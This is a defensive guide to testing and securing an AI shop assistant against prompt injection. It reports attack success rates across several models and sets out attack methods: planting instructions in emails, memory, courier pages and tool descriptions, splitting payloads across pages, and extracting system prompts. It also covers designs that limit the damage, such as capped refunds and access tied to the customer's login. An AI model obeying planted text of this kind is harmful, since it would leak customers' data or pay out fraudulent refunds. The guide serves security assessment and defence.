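The assessor should start with the harm and write down goals whose success or failure the logs will show. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker had three such goals against a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attacker achieved all three. It had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, which a stranger would probably lack, but an insider or a patient customer might learn much of the same information.

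For the shop, suitable goals would be to obtain a refund on an unpaid test order, send a fictitious customer's address outside the company, put a false return period in an answer, and add a new note to memory. A fifth could be to keep a conversation running until it reaches a spending limit, since Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences protects against attacks on availability. The records and accounts must be fake, and the outside address that receives the data must belong to the tester.

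Next, the assessor plants content for each goal in every channel, including emails, attached images, a copy of the courier's page, delivery notes in the order database and the assistant's memory. The distinctions that Chang and colleagues draw are a useful checklist. Some planted text should be visible and some hidden, and some should come from a source that the shop trusts, such as a supplier or an employee's account. Some should be split between two pages, because a filter that checks pages one at a time may find nothing wrong with either. In the memory tests, the assessor deletes the original text and checks for harm in a new session.

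The assistant must have honest work to do during the test. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around five kinds of task in which an agent needs what it reads. The examples from the shop are invented:

| What the agent must do | Honest task at the shop | What planted text tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Use a particular tool | Look up an order | The tool, for example a refund in place of the lookup |
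| Copy a value | Enter the parcel number from the courier's page in a claim form | The number |
| Decide on a condition | Offer a replacement if the courier's page lists the parcel as lost | The apparent status of the parcel |
| Compare or calculate | Find the cheapest kettle in a supplier's price list | The result of the comparison |
| Follow instructions it finds | Carry out the steps in a manufacturer's returns guide | The list of steps, by adding one the shop never meant to allow |

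Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on these tasks. The stronger ones stopped almost all attacks on the choice of tool and on delegated instructions, but did little against attacks on values, conditions and calculations. They check whether the agent is allowed to make a given tool call, and submitting a claim form with the wrong parcel number is still allowed. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the success rates are out of date. But the pattern has lasted, because the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna in November 2026 also changed content rather than the sequence of actions.

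A false parcel status might contain no instruction, only a lie that would also deceive a human employee. The shop can avoid this by getting the status directly from the courier's database. Tests of the other tasks still need a clear rule for what counts as a failure, because the returns guide is supposed to influence the assistant. The assessor should write down which steps the shop permits before running the test, to avoid arguments about each result afterwards.

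Each case needs many runs in fresh sessions, since a model can respond differently to the same text. The assessor records three figures: the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the share of honest tasks that the assistant completes. The same run can count as both a successful attack and a completed task, because an assistant may answer the customer correctly and also leak her address. Runs without planted text provide the baseline completion rate for honest tasks.

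If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit is about 10% after 30 failed attempts and 1% after 300. It applies only to attacks like those in the test. The 40 original AgentDojo cases gave a limit of about 7%, but the success rate on the rewritten cases was more than twice that.

### Why the number of attempts matters

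Many reports give the chance that one attempt succeeds, but sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A product that blocks 99% of attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document that describes a supplier's tests of a new model. According to VentureBeat's report on it, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make success almost certain. In the test, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

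The likely reason is that the average combines easy targets with very hard ones. Suppose a product has 100 features, and attacks succeed 10% of the time against ten of them and never against the other 90. The average chance per attempt is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on each feature, an attacker will almost certainly have broken only the ten weak ones, which is 10% of the features rather than the 63% expected if each had a 1% chance of breaking per attempt. An assessor should therefore look at results for each goal and channel separately, so that the shop can see which features are weak.

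Dependence can also help the attacker. Attackers who adapt to a product do better against it than fixed test sets suggest. A text that has worked once may also work in the next customer's session or on another shop that uses the same model. A hundred shops could then suffer losses on the same day, even though each had correctly estimated that its own chance of a loss was small.

The way a supplier counts successful attacks can also hide this. In a test of its browser assistant, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each simulated environment and reported successes as a percentage of all attempts. If such a test had 100 environments, a result of 1% would mean 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. An operator couldn't tell from the percentage alone whether the attacker had broken into every environment once or into a single environment 100 times.

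### The newest attack success rates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own test, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

The card also gives results on 1,810 attacks from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July, had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test and no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

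| Model | Test | How the test counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Chang and colleagues, 40 rewritten cases, November 2026 | Per case | 17.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection, September 2026 | Per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, September 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Per query | 3.77% |
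| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, July 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, July 2026 | Share of scenarios | 0% |

Attack success rates are clearly falling, and each supplier's newer model did much better than its predecessor on the same test. Comparing suppliers is harder because, although the tests behind the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra both allowed 15 attempts, the attacks and the safeguards in use may have differed.

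The Decoder's headline is stronger than the evidence supports. The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. GPT-5.6 Luna also had a perfect score until Chang and colleagues changed the cases.

One model's results can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 3.77% of indirect injections in OpenAI's main test. But when OpenAI showed it a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as requests for private information, it complied in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure does not describe ordinary use. Astra read and interacted with the board in some runs but followed none of the requests.

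TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the GPT-5.6 figures are not the chance that a particular product will suffer a breach, and the same is true of the other percentages. The shop can use the published rates to choose between models, but it must run its own test to learn how its assistant performs.

### Training the model to resist

The improvement comes at least partly from training on attacks. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and still finished the user's task. If resisting were enough, a defender could earn the reward by doing nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

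In a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. After the new training, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those that a user types) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked for excessive refusals and losses in ordinary ability, and found neither.

These figures partly measure how well a model resists the attacker that helped train it. Outside tests are more informative for an operator, and Sol's 27.0% within 15 attempts on those tests looks much less reassuring than 0.05%. The training did carry over to some extent, since Astra, which OpenAI trained the same way, also improved against Gray Swan's attacks.

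Training suits operators because it costs them nothing extra per request and needs no change to the application. But the supplier controls it, so the shop can't adjust it to its own refund policy, and a model update may change the results even if the shop's code stays the same. An operator that runs an open-weight model could train it further, but some attacks may still succeed. In the test by Chang and colleagues, 17.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against SecAlign-70B, an open model specially trained to resist injection, the same share as against the undefended Luna.

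### Separate detectors

A detector examines incoming text, or the agent's behaviour, for signs of an injection. It can block the text, remove the suspicious part or alert an employee. The operator can choose and adjust the detector, and keep it when the model changes.

Chang and colleagues ran three detectors on the rewritten cases with GPT-5.6 Luna. A small classifier based on DeBERTa, an older language model, reduced the successful attacks from seven to three, but the agent then completed only 40% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find and delete planted instructions, also left three successes and preserved 90% of the tasks. MELON compares what the agent does with and without the user's request, on the theory that an injected action will appear in both. It let through eight, one more than no detector at all. (A design that limits the agent's actions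 did best against attacks, with one success, at a heavy cost in completed tasks.)

With 40 cases, the difference between seven successful attacks and three could be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be due to chance, and it may matter more to a shop. An operator who saw only the attack success rates would consider the DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor equally good.

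MELON's result probably has to do with the kind of attack. The rewritten instructions applied only under a condition and changed content within actions the user had requested, so there was no extra action for the comparison to detect. Other detectors can miss attacks for different reasons. A small classifier may be unable to process a language or encoding that the main model handles easily, and a detector that examines emails one by one can miss an attack split across two of them.

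False alarms are a problem even for an accurate detector, because most emails are honest. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and the detector catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will raise about eleven alarms a day, and roughly one in twelve will be real. Any shop with few attacks and many customers will have a similar ratio. If the detector silently discards what it flags, about ten honest customers a day will get no reply.

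Detectors also take time and computing power. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, MELON nearly doubled the time per task and more than doubled the input tokens. Task Shield, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, took about three times as long as an undefended agent. Some defences made the agent faster, but only because it gave up early on legitimate tasks.

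The shop can use both kinds of defence, since they fail in partly different ways. It should choose the model with the best results in outside tests, then run its own test with the detector on and off, and keep the detector only if it stops attacks without disrupting too many legitimate tasks. Either way, the detector's log gives the shop its own count of blocked attempts.

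## Limiting what a misled model can do

Every model and detector whose results appear above let some attacks through in at least one test. OWASP therefore advises developers in its 2026 list to assume the model will sometimes be fooled, as the security-testing company Citadelo (2026) explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: What Actually Changed*. The resulting harm depends mainly on the code around the model, which the operator controls.

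### From a model's reply to a working attack

A language model produces only text, which does harm when another program runs it as a command, displays it as a web page or opens it as an address. OWASP calls passing this text on unchecked "improper output handling". *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight such routes, five from published cases and three constructed by analogy. The model usually carries the attacker's influence to an already unsafe component that the attacker could not otherwise reach, rather than creating a new flaw.

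When an application queries a database, parameterised queries protect commands whose structure the programmer has fixed. They are not enough if the model writes the whole command, because an attacker can then influence the structure too. In that case, the operator also needs a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and code that rejects any command that would change or delete records.

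The same problem arises with shell commands, which control a computer's operating system. In 2025 the security company Snyk reported a flaw in a server that lets models use Amazon's cloud tools. The server would also run a second command added to the end of the expected one. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where strangers cannot reach them directly, but a stranger could hide an instruction in a code file. A coding assistant that read the file might then add the extra command to an innocent request, such as listing stored files. A program can avoid this by passing the command's name and inputs separately, with no shell to interpret them.

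Web pages can run a model's output as well. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got DeepSeek's chatbot to decode a string that contained a script, and the chat page ran the script, which could read the user's login token. A filter on the user's input would probably have missed the script because it was still encoded. The page should convert special characters so that the browser displays the reply as plain text, and load images only from sites the operator has listed.

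Assistants that run in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands, have a similar weakness. Terminals respond to certain invisible character sequences by moving the cursor or erasing text, so a reply that contains them could hide what the assistant has just done. The assistant's code should remove these sequences from anything it prints.

### The 2023 studies and what followed

To measure these dangers, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a job-advertising site with a chatbot that turned questions into database commands. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for building such applications. Against a version that could issue several commands in a row, six of their seven attacks succeeded in all 30 runs and the other in 60% of runs.

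Three of the attacks needed only a plain request because the prompt did not forbid it. The researchers then instructed the model never to change the database or show one user another's records. An attacker still obtained another user's records by claiming to be that user. Two more attacks used text planted in a job advertisement. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, and the other replaced a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account.

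These attacks worked on most of the other six models too, although GPT-4 needed more elaborate prompts. All seven models are now obsolete, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not get similar techniques to work on newer ones. The defences have aged better because the main ones do not depend on the model. A read-only database account stopped all four attacks that altered the database. For the two that read other people's data, the researchers wrote code that changed each command before it ran. If customer 5 of the shop got the model to issue `select * from orders`, the same method would turn the command into:

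`select * from (select * from orders where customer_id = 5) as own_orders`

The database would then return only her own orders, however she had worded her request. Rewriting a command took about 2 milliseconds.

Neither measure stopped the false answer about jobs, because producing it required no forbidden command. A second model that inspected the database's results did stop it, adding about 0.4 seconds per question. The researchers consider this only a partial defence, since an attacker may be able to fool the second model too.

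In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on the operator's server. Many frameworks had the model write code to solve a problem, such as a calculation, and then ran the code without adequate checks. The researchers traced paths from the functions that accept a user's question to those that execute code, and found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws.

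The researchers then picked 51 applications that looked vulnerable and successfully attacked 17 of them, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Because of how the applications were picked, the success rate of one in three does not apply to LLM-integrated applications in general.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, and five researchers worked out how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 41 (1.4%) require a language model to play a part in the attack. In 34 of these, other code mishandles the model's output. In 20 cases it runs code or expressions that the model generated, in seven it runs the model's database queries, in four it displays the output unsafely, and in three it parses the output or passes it on unsafely. The remaining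 seven of the 41 depend on the model choosing a tool or the tool's inputs.

Public records contain few of these flaws, but 51.2% of them are rated critical. An assessor should therefore check for them even though improper output handling fell to tenth place on OWASP's list. The count also excludes flaws in code that operators write for their own products, such as the shop's refund tool.

Coding agents may not be able to repair such flaws reliably. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of agent and model, and 16 failed to fix any of the flaws in at least one category. Patches often passed the security tests or the functional tests, but not both, so an operator who uses an agent for repairs needs to run both kinds of test.

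### Rules in the prompt are a weak limit

Operators may put their limits in the system prompt because doing so takes only a few minutes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this approach on a concert-ticket assistant whose one tool could open any web address. The assistant could even open the server's administrative pages, which outsiders could not reach because only programs on the same machine had access.

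In April 2026 the researchers tried four direct attacks ten times each on each of seven models. With no rules in the prompt, Llama 3.3 did what the attacker wanted in all 40 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in 17. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did. The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others, which stopped every direct attack.

An attack hidden in a concert review, which falsely stated that the operator had extended the list of addresses, was harder to stop. Llama 3.3 followed the review in all ten attempts when the prompt had rules, and in six when it had none. For GPT-oss 120B, successful attacks fell from five to none with the rules, and the other five models resisted with or without them. The review used in the tests with rules also contained extra text designed to defeat them, so the rules may not have made Llama 3.3 more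 vulnerable. But an operator cannot assume that a rule that works on one model will work on another.

A limit enforced in code applies whichever model the application uses. For example, the model could supply only the name of a concert, and the program could build the address from it. The operator can also allow outgoing connections only to listed destinations, which helps if the program's own check fails.

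### Excessive agency in three parts

OWASP divides excessive agency into excessive functions, permissions and autonomy. Citadelo illustrates them with a tool that summarises a user's email. The tool only needs to read messages, so the ability to send them is an excessive function. If the tool can send messages as any user in the company, it has excessive permissions. If it sends them without asking the user to confirm, it has excessive autonomy.

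Removing the send function is the best repair, because it leaves nothing to permit or approve. A developer might not notice the function if it came with a ready-made email package. If the product has to send replies, the developer might allow them only to the original sender. The original sender may be the attacker, though, so the tool must also keep other people's information out of the reply.

The general principle is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. OWASP also recommends avoiding open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command or opens any address. The shop's assistant needs a tool that looks up one order, which is much safer than one that accepts any database command. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer unusual questions, such as which kettle customers return most often, until somebody writes a tool to answer them.

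### Why tools should use the customer's rights

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report a case much like the shop's assistant. A public chatbot gave out customers' email addresses and delivery details to anyone who supplied an order number. Order numbers were a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were only a million possibilities, and the chatbot did not limit attempts. The attacker hardly had to mislead the model, because the lookup tool could read every order and no part of the application checked who was asking.

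The shop can prevent this by taking the customer's identity from her login and having the lookup tool search only her orders. The model must not supply the identity, because an attacker could then claim to be someone else, as in the 2023 tests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Security teams therefore have to check whom the agent is acting for.

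Limiting the assistant to the customer's access rights protects other customers, but it does not protect her from a hostile web page that the assistant reads during her session. It also gives little protection if the user is an employee with access to every order. The shop could give staff a separate version that handles one order at a time.

Email poses another problem because the sender hasn't logged in and an attacker can forge the sender's address. The part of the assistant that reads email should therefore have no access to customer records. It can reply with a link to the login page so the customer can log in and continue there.

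### Tools, packages and model files from outside

Operators often build their products from other people's components, including tools. A tool's description is part of the hidden context, so whoever writes it can give the model instructions. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs drew attention to tool poisoning, an attack that hides hostile instructions in these descriptions. The model reads the description before the tool is called, so a poisoned tool can do harm without running, for instance by changing how the model uses a different tool. The shop should keep a copy of each description it has approved and refuse to load the tool if the text changes.

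Software packages are harder to check because there are so many. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. The applications relied on 8,862 library versions. Developers had listed 6,089 of these, which in turn required the other 2,773. The researchers found 1,229 recorded vulnerabilities in the libraries. Many of the applications are probably small demonstrations, and a recorded vulnerability is not always exploitable in a given product. But a shop that checked only the packages it had chosen could miss many of the ones it was running.

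In the later study, Ma, Rong and colleagues report that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities need a language model in the attack. The rest are ordinary software flaws, which standard scanners and updates can deal with. Neither helps against a package that an attacker has altered and nobody has reported yet. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping each package at an exact version and testing updates before installing them.

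Some model file formats can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. Ma, Rong and colleagues cite a flaw in Transformers, a widely used model library, that let a crafted file run an attacker's code before the model had processed any text. Formats that store only numbers avoid this risk.

An attacker can also alter a model's parameters so that it misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect the change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend digital signatures on model files, isolated environments for loading them, and a written inventory of components. A signature shows that the file is the one its publisher signed, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. The inventory may take some work to compile, since only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications on Hugging Face stated which models they used.

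### Meta's Rule of Two

Least privilege cannot fully protect the shop, because the assistant has a legitimate need for customer records, outside text and the refund tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this combination. It asks whether an agent:

- processes untrustworthy input,
- can reach sensitive systems or private data, and
- can change something or communicate with the outside.

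An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an inbox assistant to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The designer can block this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it without access to private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

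The rule is harder to satisfy in the shop's chat window. The assistant reads untrusted messages from the customer, can see her orders and can issue refunds, so it has all three properties even if it never opens an email. The shop can't remove any of them without losing the product, so it needs the reliable check. This can be code in the refund tool that verifies the order and limits the payment.

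Splitting work into separate sessions helps only if saved notes cannot carry untrusted text from one session to the next. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false answers and that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and does not measure how many tasks they would complete.

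### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe more specific designs. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what an agent can still do safely under restrictions. Once it has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Six patterns follow from this principle:

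| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | The model cannot discuss or act on what the action found |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Outside text cannot add a tool call | Outside text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
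| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document cannot affect how the others are read | A document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers under labels that the planner can use but not open | Outside text never reaches the model that has tools | A stored answer can be false |
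| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the program handles outside text | Outside text cannot change the program | Outside text can change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | The message cannot directly shape the answer | The model loses details of the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot. In a shop's chatbot, the model could translate a customer's message into one of a dozen actions, such as showing her latest order's status. Ordinary code would then carry out the action and display the result. A hostile delivery note in the order record would appear on her screen but never reach the model.

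This design suits routine questions, but it cannot follow the steps in a manufacturer's returns guide, because those steps are in the outside text. A fixed plan has the same problem, because the model would have to write it before seeing the guide. A shop employee could turn the guide into a menu item once, which is safer but takes time for every new manufacturer.

### CaMeL and its successors

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the dual-model and code patterns into a full system in 2025. It is called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains that CaMeL controls both the agent's plan and the data that passes through it. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to send an invoice to her accountant, whose address is in an email she forwarded. The system would handle the request in four steps:

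1. A planning model sees only the customer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The invoice's label might name the customer and the shop as its readers.
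4. Before sending the invoice, the interpreter checks the operator's policy, for example that the recipient must be one of the permitted readers.

An instruction hidden in the email could not add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees what the second model returns. It might make the second model return the attacker's address, but the policy would then block the invoice, since the attacker is not a permitted reader. The accountant isn't one either, so the policy would also block the legitimate request until the customer approved the address.

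According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. With the checks off, CaMeL would still follow a fixed plan, but an attacker could change the address.

*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and the language itself enforces the rules. The paper proves that, under these rules, untrusted data cannot influence results that should be independent of it. On the banking tasks, an agent written in the language did about as well as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Strict tracking of information therefore need not make an agent fail half its tasks. The guarantee still depends on the operator labelling the data correctly and choosing sensible exceptions.

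The benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined never require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so they would overstate how well these designs work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tries a harder setting, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Planning in advance still worked for many tasks, especially when the planner wrote checks into the plan for different situations that might arise. Performance depended mainly on the planner's ability, so it should improve with better models. The main obstacle was tasks in which the next step depends on information that appears along the way.

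Other successors address different gaps. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *ACE* protects the planner from poisoned tool descriptions. The model first describes the tools it would need, using only the user's request, and *ACE* then matches those descriptions to the installed tools. *SPA* (2026) notes that this approach fails when no installed tool matches or when the request is too vague to show what is needed.

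The shop probably does not need anything this elaborate for most of its work, because a fixed menu can handle order questions and simple refunds. A CaMeL-like design is better suited to an office assistant that must combine private files, outside messages and several tools in ways its developer cannot list in advance.

### When to ask a person

Requiring human approval for risky actions lets the operator keep a useful function. Citadelo recommends it for actions such as sending, deleting and paying. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Neither they nor Meta says how often this happens, so an operator cannot assume a particular success rate for its reviewers.

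Reviewers lose concentration when they rarely see a reason to refuse. Suppose an employee reviews 200 refunds a day, one of which is fraudulent. Approving every refund without looking would be correct 99.5% of the time, while spending a minute on each would take more than three hours. If code decided the small refunds and the employee saw only the 15 largest, careful review would take about 15 minutes.

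The reviewer also needs reliable information, because a misled model might describe a fraudulent refund as a routine correction. The approval screen should therefore take the amount, recipient and order number from the tool call, and show the payment history from the shop's records. The server must verify that the employee clicked the button, a check that was missing from Claude for Chrome.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, costly and easy to check. Code can check whether a customer has already received a refund for the same kettle, without the fatigue that affects employees. People are more useful for cases that require judgement, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a broken kettle.

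### A limit on refunds

The shop can limit its losses from refunds without knowing how often attacks succeed. Suppose the refund tool pays at most 50 euros per order and makes at most 40 automatic refunds a day (both figures are invented). Anything above either limit goes to an employee. The most the tool can pay out automatically in a day is:

50 × 40 = 2,000 euros

This holds whatever anyone tells the model. If an attack starts on Friday and nobody notices until Monday, the loss over the three days is at most 6,000 euros. Legitimate refunds also count towards the limit of 40, so the attacker would usually get less. An alert after 25 refunds could let an employee step in before the limit is reached.

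The calculation is correct only if the code closes several loopholes. The 50-euro limit must apply to the whole order, or an attacker could split a 200-euro refund into four without involving the employee. The tool must count refunds from every channel together and process simultaneous requests one at a time. Otherwise two requests could both read a count of 39 and both go through. The tool must also count refunds over the previous 24 hours, because a counter that resets at midnight would allow 4,000 euros in refunds within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

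The model must not have a tool that can change the limits. Other tools that give away money, such as one that issues vouchers, need their own limits. The refund tool should also check that the customer paid for the order and send the money back to the original payment method. An attacker would then need a real, paid order for every refund, which would make the theft slower and easier to trace.

The limit can delay refunds for honest customers, though this will be rare if the shop usually makes 25 small refunds a day. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 60 refund requests in a day, 20 customers will have to wait for an employee. An attacker could use up the 40 refunds just to cause delays, so the shop may also want a lower limit for each account. Raising the daily limit by ten refunds would shorten the queue on busy days but add 500 euros to the largest possible daily loss.

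Customer records need stricter protection, because the shop can't recover them after a leak and a single reply could contain thousands. Restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders is the closest equivalent to the refund limit. To get the records of 1,000 customers, an attacker would then have to succeed in 1,000 customers' sessions.

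## Protecting private data and the computing bill from hostile users

A capped refund tool and an order lookup tied to the login stop a dishonest customer from stealing much money or reading other people's orders directly. They can still copy the assistant's instructions, search the shared parts of the product for other customers' data, run up the computing bill, or try to hold the shop to a promise it never authorised.

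### Extracting the hidden context

The hidden context is part of the same sequence as the user's message, so a user can ask the model to repeat it. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how easily users could exploit this. They obtained the instructions of 197 randomly chosen GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build on ChatGPT, and gave them to seven models. They tried 42 attacks in 14 categories, such as requesting the instructions in another language or hiding the request in code, and ten attacks that combined several methods. An attack succeeded if the reply contained more than 80% of the instructions' words in the right order.

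Without any defence, the best single attack recovered between 84% and 99% of the instructions, depending on the model. GPT-4 leaked the most. The researchers then tested 14 versions of a defensive text telling the model to keep its instructions secret. On GPT-4, the best single attack then recovered only 3%, and the best combined attack 5%. On Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, both still recovered 90%. GPT-4 was probably better at following instructions in general, so attacks worked well on it until the operator added a rule against disclosure.

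All seven models are obsolete, and these 42 attacks would probably succeed less often today because suppliers have trained newer models to resist familiar manipulation. But the 3% figure understates the risk. It is the result for one attack across many chatbots, while a real attacker can try every attack on the same chatbot. A reply that paraphrased the instructions, or revealed half of them, counted as a failed attack. And if one of the shop's customers succeeds and posts the instructions online, anyone can read them, even if every other customer failed.

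In its 2026 list, OWASP therefore advises developers to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", as Invicti quotes it. It treats disclosure mainly as something that makes other attacks easier, and rates its severity from informational to critical, depending on what the disclosed text contains.

Most of the shop's prompt is of little use to an attacker. Revealing instructions to be polite or a returns policy that is already on the website does no harm. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025. A rule that the assistant accepts claims under 50 euros without a photograph is more useful, because a dishonest customer would then claim 49. An attacker can learn from the tool descriptions which actions to aim for and what input each one needs. Leaking a database password in the prompt would be serious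 in itself. Disclosure can also hurt a business whose product is mostly a clever prompt, since a rival could copy it in an afternoon.

The assessor can read the whole hidden context and ask what would go wrong if the shop printed it on its home page. Passwords should move to the client, which can add them to a tool call after the model has requested it. Rules that protect money should move to the tool's code, where knowing them doesn't help anyone get round them. The shop may still tell the model not to reveal the rest, and can block replies that contain long passages of the prompt. These measures will stop casual attempts, though a translated or encoded copy would get past a simple text comparison.

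### How one customer's data reaches another

Many assistants find information by searching a retrieval store. The operator splits documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest vectors, regardless of whose data they contain. If a shop stores old support emails to help answer new questions, a customer who asks about a cracked kettle may retrieve another customer's complaint about the same problem, including that customer's home address.

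The shop could tell the model not to reveal such details, but the Raccoon attacks defeated this kind of rule. It is much safer to keep the passage out of the model's input sequence. Each passage needs a label listing who may read it, and the search must consider only passages that the logged-in customer may read. If the software instead picks the five closest passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, the customer may get one useful passage or none, which tempts developers to loosen the filter. The code should also check current permissions at each search, because a stored copy can keep its old label after somebody restricts the original.

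These measures don't help if a stranger can open the database directly. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes an exposed retrieval database that belonged to My Jedai, a Russian chatbot company. It held 341 collections of documents for different chatbots. Many contained only public material, but one held the survey responses, email addresses and countries of 571 people who had probably never heard of My Jedai. They were participants in a programme for creators run by the design company Canva.

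Such mistakes may be common in self-hosted AI tools. The security company Intruder scanned about a million exposed services, found partly by searching for web addresses that begin with terms such as "ai" or "llm". Many were fresh installations that required no login because authentication was off by default, and some exposed real users' data. The sampling method makes the scan a poor guide to how many installations are unprotected overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites IBM's 2025 breach report, in which 13% of organisations reported AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. If nearly all the other organisations lacked them too, the 97% figure would be weak evidence of what caused the breaches.

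Caches, which reuse earlier results to save work, are a less obvious way for private data to leak. Some applications store complete answers and return them when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. If one customer asks where her parcel is, the next customer to ask might receive the first customer's delivery address. The shop should share only stored answers that are the same for everybody, such as the opening hours, and keep all others under the customer's own account.

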